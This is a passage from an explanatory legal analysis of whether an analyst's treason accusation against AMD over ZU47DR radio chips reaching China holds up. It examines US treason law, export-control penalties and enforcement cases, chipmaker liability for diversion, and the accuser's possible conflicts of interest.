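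Article III, section 3 of the Constitution limits treason to levying war against the country or helping its enemies by "giving them Aid and Comfort". A conviction requires either a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same "overt act", meaning something the accused visibly did. Section 2381 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code applies the crime to anyone "owing allegiance to the United States". The penalty is death, or at least five years in prison and a fine of at least $10,000.

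Congress can set the punishment for treason but can't widen the Constitution's definition of it. James Madison thought the definition too narrow when the Constitutional Convention debated it in 1787, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Treason Clause*. He later defended it as protection against political factions that might invent "new fangled and artificial treasons" to use against each other.

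Selling chips doesn't count as levying war. Larson (2017) explains in *Treason and Cyberwarfare* that early American courts required a group of people to assemble and use force. Any treason case against AMD would therefore have to be about helping an enemy.

### Is China an enemy?

Patel's post, as Tom's Hardware quoted it, calls China an "adversary". Carlton Larson, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, is one of the few specialists in American treason law. In Civics 101's *Treason*, a public radio interview, he says the law treats an adversary like any other country at peace with the United States, so Russia has the same status as Canada. He also says that giving military secrets to China is a crime but not treason. If he is right, it is hard to see how selling China a commercial chip could be treason.

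The treason statute doesn't define "enemies". Vladeck (2017) looked to the Alien Enemy Act of 1798, which covers citizens of a country on which the United States has declared war. The Act also covers invasions, which Vladeck didn't mention. Congress last declared war in 1942. Vladeck accepted, for the sake of argument, that treason law might extend to undeclared wars such as Vietnam, but he thought it required at least an armed conflict. Maurer (2025), in *On Treason and Traitors*, agrees and says English and American courts have read the word this way for more than 600 years.

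Vladeck's best example is *United States v. McWilliams*, a case from the Second World War. The charges included acts on behalf of Nazi Germany between 1933 and 1940. The court rejected that part because Germany did not legally become an enemy until December 1941, more than two years after it started the war in Europe. By the same reasoning, if the United States and China went to war in 2027, a chip sale in 2025 still wouldn't be treason.

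It is less clear how much fighting is enough, or whether an enemy has to be a country. In 2006 a grand jury indicted Adam Gadahn, an American who had appeared in al-Qaeda propaganda videos. Crane and Pearlstein's *Treason Clause* describes him as the only person charged with treason against the United States since 1954. A drone strike killed him before trial, so no court decided whether al-Qaeda counted as an enemy. But American forces were fighting al-Qaeda, and they aren't fighting China.

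Chinese cyberattacks don't change this by themselves. Larson argues that a cyberattack creates a state of war only if the country under attack chooses to treat it as an act of war.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the blog Informed Comment (2022) challenged the usual rule, arguing that nuclear powers can become enemies without any military violence because they can't risk fighting each other directly. This argument would apply to China too, and it points to a real oddity in the rule, which may never cover help to the countries most able to harm the United States. But the US government faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union for four decades and charged Americans who spied for it with espionage, not treason. The blog's reading would also let prosecutors decide which hostile relationships count, and the framers wrote a narrow definition to prevent that kind of discretion.

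The US government wasn't treating China as a wartime enemy in 2026. AMD and Nvidia had agreed the previous year to pay the government 15% of their Chinese revenues, according to Semafor's *White House takes aim at US tech firms* (2025). Globes' *חקירות ותחקירים* ("Investigations and exposés") reported from congressional documents that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved exports of almost 880,000 advanced AMD and Nvidia chips to companies with links to China. These included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon had linked to the Chinese military. The chips were AI chips, not ZU47DRs, and some may never have shipped. Still, prosecutors would struggle to persuade a court that China was an enemy while the government was approving such sales and taking a share of the revenue.

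### What happened to the Rosenbergs

Prosecutors accused Julius and Ethel Rosenberg of passing atomic secrets, which are far more dangerous than a radio chip, to the Soviet Union, but did not charge them with treason. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Rosenberg Trial* explains that the charge was conspiracy to commit espionage. The case concerned secrets passed in wartime, when the Soviet Union was fighting on America's side. By the trial in 1951, American troops were fighting communist forces in Korea, but the United States was still formally at peace with the Soviet Union.

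China's position was different during the Korean War, when Chinese troops were fighting Americans. An American who sold radar parts to China in 1951 might have had reason to fear a treason charge. The fighting ended with the armistice of 1953.

The prosecutors and the trial judge called the Rosenbergs traitors, although the charge was espionage. The couple argued on appeal that the government had in effect convicted them of treason without the constitutional safeguards, but the appeals court rejected this in *United States v. Rosenberg* (1952). Espionage, like treason, could be punished by death. Judge Jerome Frank began the court's opinion by noting that two of the defendants would have to die if the judgments stood, and the government executed both Rosenbergs the following year.

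More than forty years later, prosecutors also charged Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, with espionage rather than treason. In UC Davis School of Law's *Why 'treason' usually isn't treason*, Larson says this was because there was no open war in either case.

Prosecutors also have a practical reason to avoid treason charges. In an export case, as in others, they could usually charge a different offence that doesn't require an enemy, an intent to betray the country or two witnesses to the same act.

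### When does help become treason?

Even if China were an enemy, a prosecutor would have to prove that the accused helped it and intended to betray the United States. Two cases about German saboteurs who landed from submarines in June 1942 show what this proof requires.

FBI agents watched Anthony Cramer, a German-born American, drink and talk with two of the saboteurs in New York. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned his treason conviction 5–4 because nothing the agents had seen showed that he had helped the men. Cramer had also kept about $3,600 for one of them, which was much stronger evidence of aid, but prosecutors had withdrawn that charge because they lacked sufficient proof.

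The court also explained that a citizen can help the enemy without committing treason, for example by profiteering or striking in a defence plant without an "intent to betray". Helping the enemy through carelessness isn't treason either, because the accused must have meant to help.

Hans Haupt was the father of another saboteur. He let his son stay for six days, helped him buy a car and helped him look for work at a factory that made parts for bomb sights. These are normally ordinary favours from a parent, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Haupt v. United States* (1947) because each one advanced the son's mission. The trial judge had told the jury to acquit Haupt if he had wanted only to help his son as an individual, but the jury also heard that he had said he would kill his son before letting him fight Germany.

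The car purchase also shows how the two-witness rule might apply to a sale of chips. A salesman negotiated the price of the Pontiac with Haupt, and a manager saw father and son in the showroom and received the money. The court accepted the two men as witnesses to the same act, although they had seen different parts of it. In a chip case, a sales manager and a shipping clerk might be enough. Invoices and emails could support their testimony but not replace it. Larson notes that even a clear video of the crime would not be enough by itself.

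A profit motive might not protect a company's staff in wartime. Under *Cramer*, a jury may assume that people intend the natural consequences of their actions. An executive who knowingly sold radar chips to an enemy's army would have trouble convincing a jury that he or she had acted only for money.

### Who owes allegiance, and can a company?

In *Kawakita v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the treason conviction and death sentence of Kawakita, an American citizen who was also a Japanese national. During World War II he had worked in Japan as an interpreter for the Oeyama Nickel Industry company and abused American prisoners to make them work harder. The court held that American citizens owe allegiance to the United States wherever they live. It didn't matter that Oeyama was a private company or that Kawakita's contribution to the Japanese war effort was small.

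An American working for AMD in Shanghai would owe allegiance to the United States. Foreigners generally owe it only while they are in the country, a rule that Larson's *The Forgotten Constitutional Law of Treason and the Enemy Combatant Problem* (2006) applies to almost everyone present there. A Chinese engineer at AMD's California headquarters would owe allegiance, but a Malaysian broker working in Malaysia normally wouldn't. In one strange exception, during the Mexican-American War, American authorities convicted Hipolito Salazar, a Mexican citizen, of treason on Mexican soil and executed him.

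It is unclear whether AMD itself could commit treason. The statute applies to "whoever" owes allegiance, and in federal law "whoever" includes companies unless the context suggests otherwise. Here it might, because courts have based allegiance on a person's citizenship or presence in the country, and a company cannot serve the prison sentence that the statute requires. The prison requirement isn't decisive, though, because courts have fined companies under other laws that call for prison.

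The defendants in the well-known treason cases were all individuals, so those cases don't show whether a company can commit treason. Maurer counts fewer than 30 federal treason prosecutions since 1789. An investigator would probably look for the employees who approved the sale and ask what each knew.

### Applying the test to AMD

The table takes each side's account as true and applies the test to it.

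| Element | AMD's account | Patel's account |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance | AMD's American staff owe it, but whoever diverted the chips may not | The American staff behind the sale owe it |
| An enemy | Fails, because there are no open hostilities with China | Fails for the same reason |
| Aid and comfort | Fails, because AMD sent nothing to China | Unproven, because nobody has shown that the chips helped China's military |
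| Intent to betray | Fails, because AMD was at most careless | Unproven, because the alleged motive is profit |
| Two witnesses or a confession | No treasonable act by AMD to prove | None publicly known |

According to AMD, somebody else sent the chips to Shanghai. AMD might have missed obvious warnings, such as the boards that Alinx and Puzhi were advertising, but under *Cramer* negligence can't be treason. If AMD had found out and kept quiet, that wouldn't be treason either. Concealing a treason one knows about is a separate crime, misprision of treason, which applies only if someone committed treason.

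Patel's account is much worse for AMD, but a treason case would still fail because China isn't an enemy. Intent would also be a problem. Patel wrote that AMD had "found a business opportunity", which suggests greed rather than a wish to harm the United States. Maurer gives a similar example of someone who corruptly undermines American economic interests for another country's benefit, which he says may be a crime but isn't treason.

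The evidence of aid is incomplete too. Larson considers military supplies the clearest form of aid to an enemy, so a ZU47DR in a Chinese army radar would probably qualify in wartime. But Puzhi was putting its chips into boards it planned to sell worldwide, and some of those boards might have ended up in American laboratories.

### What Patel may have meant

People often use "treason" for any serious disloyalty, and Patel may have done the same. His complaint that AMD charged an adversary less than customers in its "home country" is about loyalty. But he also asked for an investigation and said the matter was "not just export violations", which makes the word sound like a legal accusation.

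His reported follow-up posts don't settle this, and no public explanation of what he meant by "treason" had turned up by 6 December 2026.

If Patel meant "treason" loosely, he used the word as many others do. Maurer's examples include Donald Trump, who has accused *The New York Times* and Barack Obama of treason, and Bruce Springsteen, who accused Trump of it on stage. Such accusations can have consequences even when no prosecutor pursues them. General Mark Milley received death threats after Trump accused him of treason over a call to his Chinese counterpart. Larson advises people to be very careful with the word because it can amount to accusing someone of a specific crime. If AMD did what Patel alleged, the crime to investigate would be the export violation, which he treated as the lesser part of the problem.

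## Which offences would a real investigation consider?

An investigator would probably start with whoever sent Puzhi's chips into China. If they had no licence, BIS could fine them without proving that they meant to break the law. The liability of everyone else in the chain, including AMD if its denial is true, would depend mainly on what they knew, or had good reason to know, when they handled the chips.

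### Fines and prison

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its penalty section, the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, makes it unlawful to violate the EAR, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause someone else to. BIS's *Part 764* lists the individual violations. The first is taking part in any transaction that the EAR prohibit, and the wording doesn't mention intent. An exporter who ships a ZU47DR to Shanghai because a clerk looked up the wrong classification code has still committed this violation.

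For each violation, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $300,000 figure rises with inflation. David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that it was about $374,000, according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*.

The flat figure matters here because Puzhi's chips may have been so cheap. Suppose someone sent 20 ZU47DRs to Shanghai in one unlicensed shipment, and BIS counted it as one violation:

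| Price per chip | Value of the shipment | Twice the value | Maximum civil fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | About $374,000 |
| $5,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | About $374,000 |
| $36,000 | $720,000 | $1,440,000 | $1,440,000 |

Below about $9,350 a chip, the price doesn't affect the maximum fine. In settlements, BIS normally takes the value from invoices and similar documents, according to *Part 766*, its rules on enforcement procedure. If it can't establish a value that way, it may use the market value, so a trader who kept no invoices could face a fine based on a much higher price.

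Three such shipments at $1,000 a chip would carry a maximum penalty of about $1.1 million. AMD's 2025 revenue was $34.6 billion, according to Freedom Bunker, which is about $1.1 million every 17 minutes. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting, which would hurt AMD far more, but it seems very unlikely to do that to one of America's largest chip companies over a few dozen radio chips.

For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the accused acted wilfully. Courts generally take this to mean that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful, but not necessarily which regulation it broke. An individual faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A company faces the same fine and can also lose the goods and the proceeds.

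### What counts as knowledge

The EAR define "knowledge" broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness if someone ignored known facts or deliberately avoided learning more. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, members of Congress criticised BIS in late 2024 for not making full use of this definition.

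BIS did use it in July 2025 against Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, a Californian chip company. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that the company sent product samples from the United States to its own facility in China, which passed them to Huawei, which is blacklisted. BIS based 11 of the 15 violations on the company having had "reason to know". The company paid $4.25 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Settles With Semiconductor Developer Over Exports of Foreign-Produced Electronics* (2025).

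In export control, a "red flag" is a warning sign that should make a seller stop and ask questions. BIS's standard examples include a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business and a freight company named as the final destination. For the ZU47DR, a red flag might be an order for 60 chips from a trading firm in Malaysia that employs no engineers. The seller could still go ahead if the buyer gave a convincing explanation and could back it up. But the law firm Hughes Hubbard warns that some red flags call for more than the customer's own assurance.

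Knowledge also matters under General Prohibition Ten, which can apply to people who had no part in the original export. It bans buying, storing, using, selling, transporting, financing or servicing an item while knowing that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it, or is about to. The ban covers foreigners as well as Americans. A Shanghai trader who sold a ZU47DR to a company across the street could therefore violate the EAR if the trader knew that the chip had entered China unlawfully.

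### What would make each party liable?

If AMD itself shipped ZU47DRs to China without a licence, it would be liable whatever its staff thought. AMD denies doing so, and its shipping records should show whether that is true.

If AMD lawfully sold the chips to a company elsewhere, their later arrival in Shanghai wouldn't by itself make AMD liable. BIS would need evidence that, before the chips left, someone at AMD knew the buyer would send them on to China or was aware of a high probability that it would. An email in which a salesperson discussed a distributor's client in Shanghai would be much stronger evidence than the low price.

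The AMD FPGA Playground, the promotion that included the P047, is harder to treat as an offence. Puzhi must have had some chips by the time it applied or soon afterwards, and AMD couldn't have helped to export chips that were already in China. General Prohibition Ten doesn't mention promoting a product, though its list of prohibited acts ends with the broad phrase "otherwise service". BIS would also have to show that AMD had knowledge, and American courts have disagreed about when the government can combine what a company's different employees knew, such as its marketing and export staff.

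Technical support could be more serious. If AMD's engineers helped a Chinese board maker with ZU47DRs that they had reason to think were in China unlawfully, BIS could treat the help as servicing the chips. It recently charged a software company, Lambda Research, over maintenance contracts on that basis.

Patel's post also changed AMD's position. If AMD traced Puzhi's chips to a particular customer and then kept supplying that customer without asking questions, it would struggle to claim ignorance of the later sales.

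A distributor that sent the chips to China itself would be liable without proof of knowledge. If it sold them to a customer in another country, its order documents would be the important evidence. A purchase order naming a Chinese company as the final customer would be very hard to explain away. A distributor could also be liable just for losing or failing to keep the records that the EAR require.

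The company that bought the chips and resold them is probably the most exposed to prosecution, because it may have made the unlicensed shipment. Investigators would mainly need to establish who sent the chips into China. An equipment maker that sold its spare chips to a broker who then sent them there would also be liable if it knew of the broker's plan. If either of them lied to the original seller about where the chips would go, the lie could be a separate violation and would help a prosecutor prove wilfulness.

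Puzhi could be liable under General Prohibition Ten if it bought the chips, soldered them onto boards or sold the boards knowing of a violation. It could also be liable for causing the export if it asked a supplier to bring the chips in without a licence. Its messages to the supplier would be the best evidence of either offence. Patel's price is more useful against Puzhi than against AMD, because a careful buyer might have wondered where a $36,000 chip selling for $1,000 came from. But an experienced board maker would know that surplus chips can be very cheap. Puzhi's openness about the chip also counts in its favour.

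Crowd Supply and its shipping partner Mouser Electronics probably had little reason to suspect a violation when the campaign began, unless someone there knew the chip's classification. An investigation would need to establish whether anyone at either company learned that the chips had entered China unlawfully and then went ahead with the sale. Tom's Hardware's report of 24 September gave them a reason to ask Puzhi for its supplier's paperwork, but it didn't prove a violation, because someone could have had a licence.

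If the companies found a violation, they wouldn't necessarily have to abandon the boards. *Part 764* allows anyone to report a violation and ask BIS for permission to deal with the item. If the boards were coming to the United States, the companies would only have to notify BIS, and could then sell them under the usual export rules. Returning the chips to the United States would not protect whoever had sent them to China.

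### How a case would run

Agents in BIS's Office of Export Enforcement can subpoena records and testimony, search for and seize goods, and make arrests. Congress has also authorised undercover investigations, so an agent could pose as a customer to find out whether anyone would sell a ZU47DR for the $1,000 that Patel reported.

The agents would probably begin with AMD and its American distributors, since a US court can order them to comply with a subpoena and punish them for contempt if they refuse. Records from a broker in Hong Kong or from Puzhi would be much harder to get. Officials do carry out checks abroad, and Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 1,840 of them in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, nearly all after the goods had shipped.

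Lying to the agents or hiding important facts from them is a separate violation. AMD's statement to Tom's Hardware normally wouldn't count, even if it was misleading, because Tom's Hardware is a news site. AMD would need to be more careful about the word "unrelated" if it repeated the statement to BIS.

If the agents found nothing, or only a minor violation, BIS could close the case or send a warning letter. *Part 766* says it often does so when a violation is isolated and careless. In the 2025 financial year, BIS sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases. If AMD had overlooked some warning signs but hadn't itself shipped anything to China, a warning letter would be more likely than a large fine.

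In more serious cases, BIS may send the company a draft of the charges and try to reach a settlement. If that fails, it issues a formal charging letter, and the company has 30 days to answer. Any allegation the company doesn't deny counts as admitted. An administrative law judge can hear the case without a jury or the rules of evidence that apply in court. The judge then recommends a decision to the head of BIS. In urgent cases, BIS can ban a company from exporting for up to 180 days without a hearing if it shows that another violation is likely.

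BIS can't bring criminal charges, so it refers criminal cases to the Justice Department, whose prosecutors have to prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt. The two agencies often work on the same case and can both impose penalties.

AMD could reduce any penalty by reporting its own violations, but only if BIS receives the report before the government has learned substantially the same facts elsewhere and begun an inquiry. Patel's public accusation therefore gave AMD a reason to move quickly if it had anything to disclose. After first notifying BIS, a company normally has 180 days to submit a full account, and BIS recommends that it review the previous five years of exports.

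AMD has promised to report any violation of law it finds. If a distributor committed the violation, the EAR would generally allow but not require AMD to report it. The report wouldn't be a voluntary self-disclosure, because AMD would be reporting someone else.

Disclosing a violation can help a company avoid prosecution. Two foreign subsidiaries of the German company Bosch had supplied more than $70 million of sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates. Bosch reported itself, cooperated and agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million, and the Justice Department decided not to prosecute, according to the National Law Review's *Bosch Becomes First Company to Receive DOJ Declination*.

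The time limit on enforcement could become a problem in Puzhi's case. BIS has five years from a violation to act, and Peters has asked Congress to extend that to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. If someone sent ZU47DRs to China in early 2024, when Alinx published its first manual, BIS would have until early 2029. BIS could no longer penalise a shipment from the summer of 2021, but anyone who knowingly resold those chips in 2026 would have committed a new violation.

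### Cadence, Shih and Lambda

Cadence Design Systems, an American company, makes software and hardware for designing chips. According to a BIS order, its Chinese subsidiary sold or lent products 56 times between 2015 and 2020 to a customer called Central South CAD Center. The name was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which is under the leadership of the Central Military Commission. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because, the Department of Justice says, it used American components in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions.

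Bacic (2025), in *American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M*, puts the sales to the university at $45.3 million. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. It also settled with BIS over 61 violations and admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred the technology. Export Compliance Daily reports a $95 million fine from BIS and $118 million from the Justice Department, and says the agencies suspended parts of these amounts, leaving a combined total of just over $140 million.

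BIS had evidence that a Cadence subsidiary sold to a blacklisted military university for years, whereas nobody has publicly linked AMD to any sale to Puzhi. Cadence's large penalty is therefore not a guide to what AMD might pay over Puzhi. The case would be a close parallel if AMD's own staff in China had sold chips to a customer they knew was using a false identity.

Yi-Chi Shih's case involved chips much more like the ZU47DR. Shih, an electrical engineer who had taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, arranged for microwave amplifier chips to be made in America and sent to China. The US control list puts powerful chips of this kind in class 3A001, which also includes the ZU47DR. Shih's chips had uses in missiles, radar and electronic warfare, and the Ninth Circuit wrote in *USA v. Shih* (2024) that he was working with engineers in China on research for a company that develops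 military weapons.

The chipmaker was a victim. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Electrical Engineer Gets 5 Years for Chinese Component Conspiracy*, an accomplice, Kiet Mai, gave Shih access to the maker's web portal by posing as a domestic customer who wanted custom chips for use in the United States. Mai pleaded guilty to smuggling and received 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine.

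A jury convicted Shih in 2019 after a six-week trial, but the judge threw out one of the export counts and sentenced him to 63 months in prison in 2021. An appeals court restored the count two years later, ruling that a jury could reasonably reject the argument that the chips were exempt as fundamental research (Export Compliance Daily, *9th Circuit Reverses Calif. Court's Acquittal of Chinese Businessman's Export Control Violation*, 2023). The judge then raised the sentence to 85 months, according to Audacy's *Hollywood Hills man sentenced to 7 years for illegal exports*. The appeals court upheld the new sentence in October 2024 because Shih had evaded national security controls.

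The same controls require a licence to send a ZU47DR to China, so somebody who tricked AMD or a distributor into supplying the chips could face years in prison. Shih's convictions also included fraud and making false statements, so his sentence isn't a reliable guide to the sentence for an export offence alone.

Lambda Research, a small American maker of optical design software, settled with BIS on 2 October 2026, a week after Patel's accusation became news. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) describes 66 alleged violations. Of these, 54 were automatic software updates, with 47 sent to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary and seven to SiCarrier, a Chinese company. BIS counted each update as a separate export. The others involved five USB keys that unlocked the software, six annual maintenance contracts and one sale to a Chinese laboratory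 without the required paperwork.

The software was lightly controlled, and most Chinese customers could have received it without a licence, but Lambda needed one for Huawei Japan and SiCarrier because they were on the Entity List. It had sold the USB keys through a Japanese distributor, but its documents identified the final customer. Lambda's managers had read news reports about Huawei Japan's listing and checked whether competitors were still selling to it, but didn't get legal advice until April 2025. BIS fined Lambda $2 million and suspended the whole fine for a year. Lambda will owe nothing after that if it keeps to the settlement.

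Hunterbrook has cited Lambda as a precedent for its findings about AMD's firmware at IEIT. But Lambda sent its own updates, as Freedom Bunker points out, and Hunterbrook doesn't know who gave IEIT the firmware. The maintenance contracts and news reports in the Lambda case are more useful for the ZU47DR. They suggest that BIS would want to know whether AMD supported Chinese ZU47DR boards, and what its managers did after they read about the P047.

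### When somebody else makes the shipment

Two cases from 2026 come closer to the alleged diversion of Puzhi's chips, because the companies that BIS penalised had used intermediaries.

In January, the German company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million for causing 13 violations. According to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company*, Exyte's Chinese affiliate had arranged for a local distributor to get 884 items, such as flowmeters and pressure transmitters, from Chinese suppliers to a factory belonging to the chipmaker SMIC. The factory was on the Entity List. The items, worth about $2.85 million, were already in China, and the distributor and suppliers were independent companies. BIS still held Exyte responsible because its affiliate had arranged the deliveries.

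In August, BIS settled with Plexon, a Texas company that makes equipment for recording brain activity. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology* says Plexon supplied eight systems, worth about $180,000 in total, to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences through its Asian distributor. BIS treated the shipments as Plexon's own exports and imposed a suspended penalty of $1.7 million. That was more than nine times the value of the goods, so a low price for the ZU47DR wouldn't necessarily mean a small fine.

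Exyte's affiliate had chosen the destination, and Plexon's systems went to the academy through Plexon's own distributor, so neither company had simply sold something to a lawful customer and lost track of it. AMD would be in a similar position if it had filled an order that a distributor placed on Puzhi's behalf. The comparison would fail if a telecoms company had bought the chips for its own products and sold the leftovers three years later.

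The largest penalties for technology companies have also been for their own sales. BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei (BIS, 2023). Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, exactly twice the value of the goods it had shipped illegally (BIS, 2026). Cadence, Bosch, and Alpha and Omega had supplied restricted customers directly or through subsidiaries.

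When outsiders divert chips, the authorities usually pursue them rather than the chipmaker. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes Operation Gatekeeper, a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025 against a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. The defendants were members of the alleged network, not the chipmaker. There doesn't appear to be any public case in which BIS penalised a chipmaker only because a lawful customer had later diverted its chips.

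### Should chipmakers be answerable for diversion?

One argument for making chipmakers answerable is that they are much easier to reach than the people who divert the chips. A broker in Hong Kong can close one company and open another, while AMD has offices, assets and detailed sales records in the United States. AMD can also refuse to supply a distributor that won't identify its customers. Its 2024 search for buyers who might be supplying Russia suggests that chipmakers can find some diversion if they have a reason to try.

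BIS can't do all of this work itself. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. He also said that too many companies had seen export controls as "a cost of doing business". Peters similarly argued in February that the maximum fines were too low to deter violations. The arithmetic for the ZU47DR supports his argument, at least in the case of a large company and a small number of chips.

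But a chipmaker often can't see what happens after the first or second sale. If it were penalized whenever one of its chips reached China, it might stop selling to small companies, universities and whole countries where diversion is common. Most of the customers it turned away would have done nothing wrong. A ZU47DR can also keep working for many years, so AMD would have to answer for the conduct of people who bought the chip used, long after its first sale.

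Liability could also discourage companies from investigating their customers, because they may find violations they helped to cause. Exyte still had to pay after reporting itself. This objection is weakened by the fact that the EAR already treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and that Exyte paid about a quarter of the maximum penalty. Still, a company that never thought to look is in a better legal position than one that looked, found something ambiguous and kept selling.

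Companies also complain, with some reason, that the government gives them less help than it used to. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the government has slowed its training and outreach while penalties have risen. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also published by CSIS, warns that compliance is becoming more burdensome. The burden would fall hardest on firms like Lambda, which had no trained export staff, and AMD can handle it more easily than most.

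A narrower duty would avoid many of these problems. The government could require makers of sensitive chips to check distributors' sales against customs data, record which serial numbers went to which buyer and answer official requests to trace a chip. BIS would then penalise a company that failed to do so, whether or not anyone had diverted its chips. The government has already moved in this direction for AI chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters of advanced chips to investigate their customers and who owns them. If a similar rule had covered the ZU47DR, AMD would have had to look harder at who was buying it.

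## How much do the accuser's standing and AMD's record tell us?

Patel runs one of the best-known research firms in the chip industry, so his claims about prices deserve more attention than those in an anonymous post. His standing lends much less support to the claim that AMD was the seller, and almost none to the charge of treason. AMD's record in China is also of limited use, because it includes no known sale of a ZU47DR to a Chinese company. It does include a joint venture that the US government blacklisted and AMD software that was found at a blacklisted server maker.

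### What SemiAnalysis sells

Patel started SemiAnalysis alone in 2020. By April 2026 it had 85 employees in 11 countries and expected more than $100 million in revenue that year, up from $20 million the year before, according to Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026). Most readers of its newsletter pay nothing, and the firm earns most of its money by selling research and data to technology companies and investors.

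SemiAnalysis says its customers include large cloud companies, hedge funds, private equity firms and government agencies. It models how many AI chips each company ships and what they cost to run. It also sells research to investors in listed companies, and checks the technology of businesses its clients are considering investing in.

The companies SemiAnalysis writes about are often its customers. Patel has said "every major company in the world" pays for its data and reports. It is unclear whether AMD does.

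### From critic to supporter of AMD

In December 2024, SemiAnalysis published a long criticism of the software for AMD's AI chips. Its staff had spent five months working with AMD to get the chips through performance tests and had sent AMD dozens of bug reports. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) say in *AMD 2.0* that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, got in touch within hours. They presented their findings to her at seven the next morning, and she then spent an hour and a half questioning their engineers and AMD's in detail. Su acknowledged many of the gaps.

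AMD acted on some of the advice. It added its chips to the automatic testing of PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, and planned a cloud service for outside developers, which SemiAnalysis had suggested. By April 2025, Patel and colleagues thought AMD's next big AI system could compete with Nvidia's if AMD built it properly.

The firm was even more positive in July 2026, two months before the treason accusation. It had originally given AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia in AI chips, but in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) saw "a great chance of success", provided AMD fixed its production problems and gave its own programmers more chips to work with. They also described regular meetings with AMD's senior managers.

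So the September post doesn't look like part of a long campaign against AMD. The July report even praised AMD's staff in China, saying that most of the company's best engineers were in Shanghai and that much of its most important AI software came from there. It didn't present this as disloyal. (Puzhi is in Shanghai too, but nothing public connects it with those engineers.)

The 2024 criticism also shows how well Patel's firm can support a claim. It was based on months of tests, and AMD could check the bugs for itself. In September, Patel gave a price but no seller, date or document. SemiAnalysis tells senior analysts in a job advertisement to "check important claims against independent evidence". An accusation of treason needs at least as much checking as a forecast of chip sales, even in a post on X, where people write more casually than in research reports.

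### Did Patel have something to gain?

No public disclosure shows Patel or SemiAnalysis betting against AMD's shares. SemiAnalysis says in its *Compliance Policies* that it monitors employees' personal accounts and restricts their trading in chip and AI securities. The firm isn't a member of FINRA, which oversees American brokers, but says its research practices meet FINRA's standards. The policy doesn't disclose Patel's own holdings.

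Wallstreetcn reports that Patel owns shares in about 20 start-ups. In September 2025, one of them, the chip company Enfabrica, made a licensing and hiring deal worth more than $900 million with Nvidia, AMD's main rival in AI chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang praised SemiAnalysis on stage in March 2026, but The Information, a technology news site, reports that Patel published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's next chips several days later. Nvidia would also gain little from a row over a radio chip, except perhaps AMD's embarrassment.

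Other connections give Patel a reason to wish AMD well. He was due to speak alongside a co-founder of the cloud company TensorWave at a SemiAnalysis event on AMD's growing role in AI. AMD co-led a funding round for TensorWave, according to Protos' *AMD loses $67 billion over China concerns*.

SemiAnalysis also has an exclusive partnership with Tema ETFs, a company that runs stock market funds. The first two funds to use SemiAnalysis's research opened on 30 June 2026. One invests in memory chips and the other in photonics, which uses light to move data. The memory fund's six largest holdings are all memory or storage companies, according to ETFRC's *Tema Memory ETF*. A fall in AMD's shares wouldn't obviously help either fund.

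A lawsuit bears more directly on how Patel handles conflicts of interest. A former employee alleges that Patel asked him to put inside information about the cloud company Fluidstack into SemiAnalysis research, after Patel had set up an investment vehicle to raise money for it. The employee says Patel fired him for refusing. Patel has countersued and says he fired the employee for misconduct. The case doesn't involve AMD, and both sides declined to comment.

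Anyone who hoped to profit from a quick fall in AMD's shares was probably disappointed. The shares reached their highest close in three months on 6 October, according to AskTraders, less than two weeks after Tom's Hardware reported the accusation. Patel could still have gained attention, which is valuable to a research firm. He has listed "have influence" among his four principles for SemiAnalysis.

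### Which of his claims does his expertise support?

Patel's knowledge is most relevant to the US volume price of $4,000 to $5,000. Part of SemiAnalysis's business is finding out what large customers actually pay. In July it estimated that AMD's share-based deals with OpenAI and Meta could give them rebates worth close to 105% of what they spent on AI systems. Someone who works with such figures is unlikely to mistake a list price for a normal one, and Patel's post distinguished between the two.

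Even so, radio chips aren't the firm's main business. The models it advertises cover data centres, AI accelerators, networking, memory and the cost of owning equipment. A specialist in those markets could easily have contacts who buy RFSoCs, but might misjudge how much surplus stock or different speed grades affect the chips' prices.

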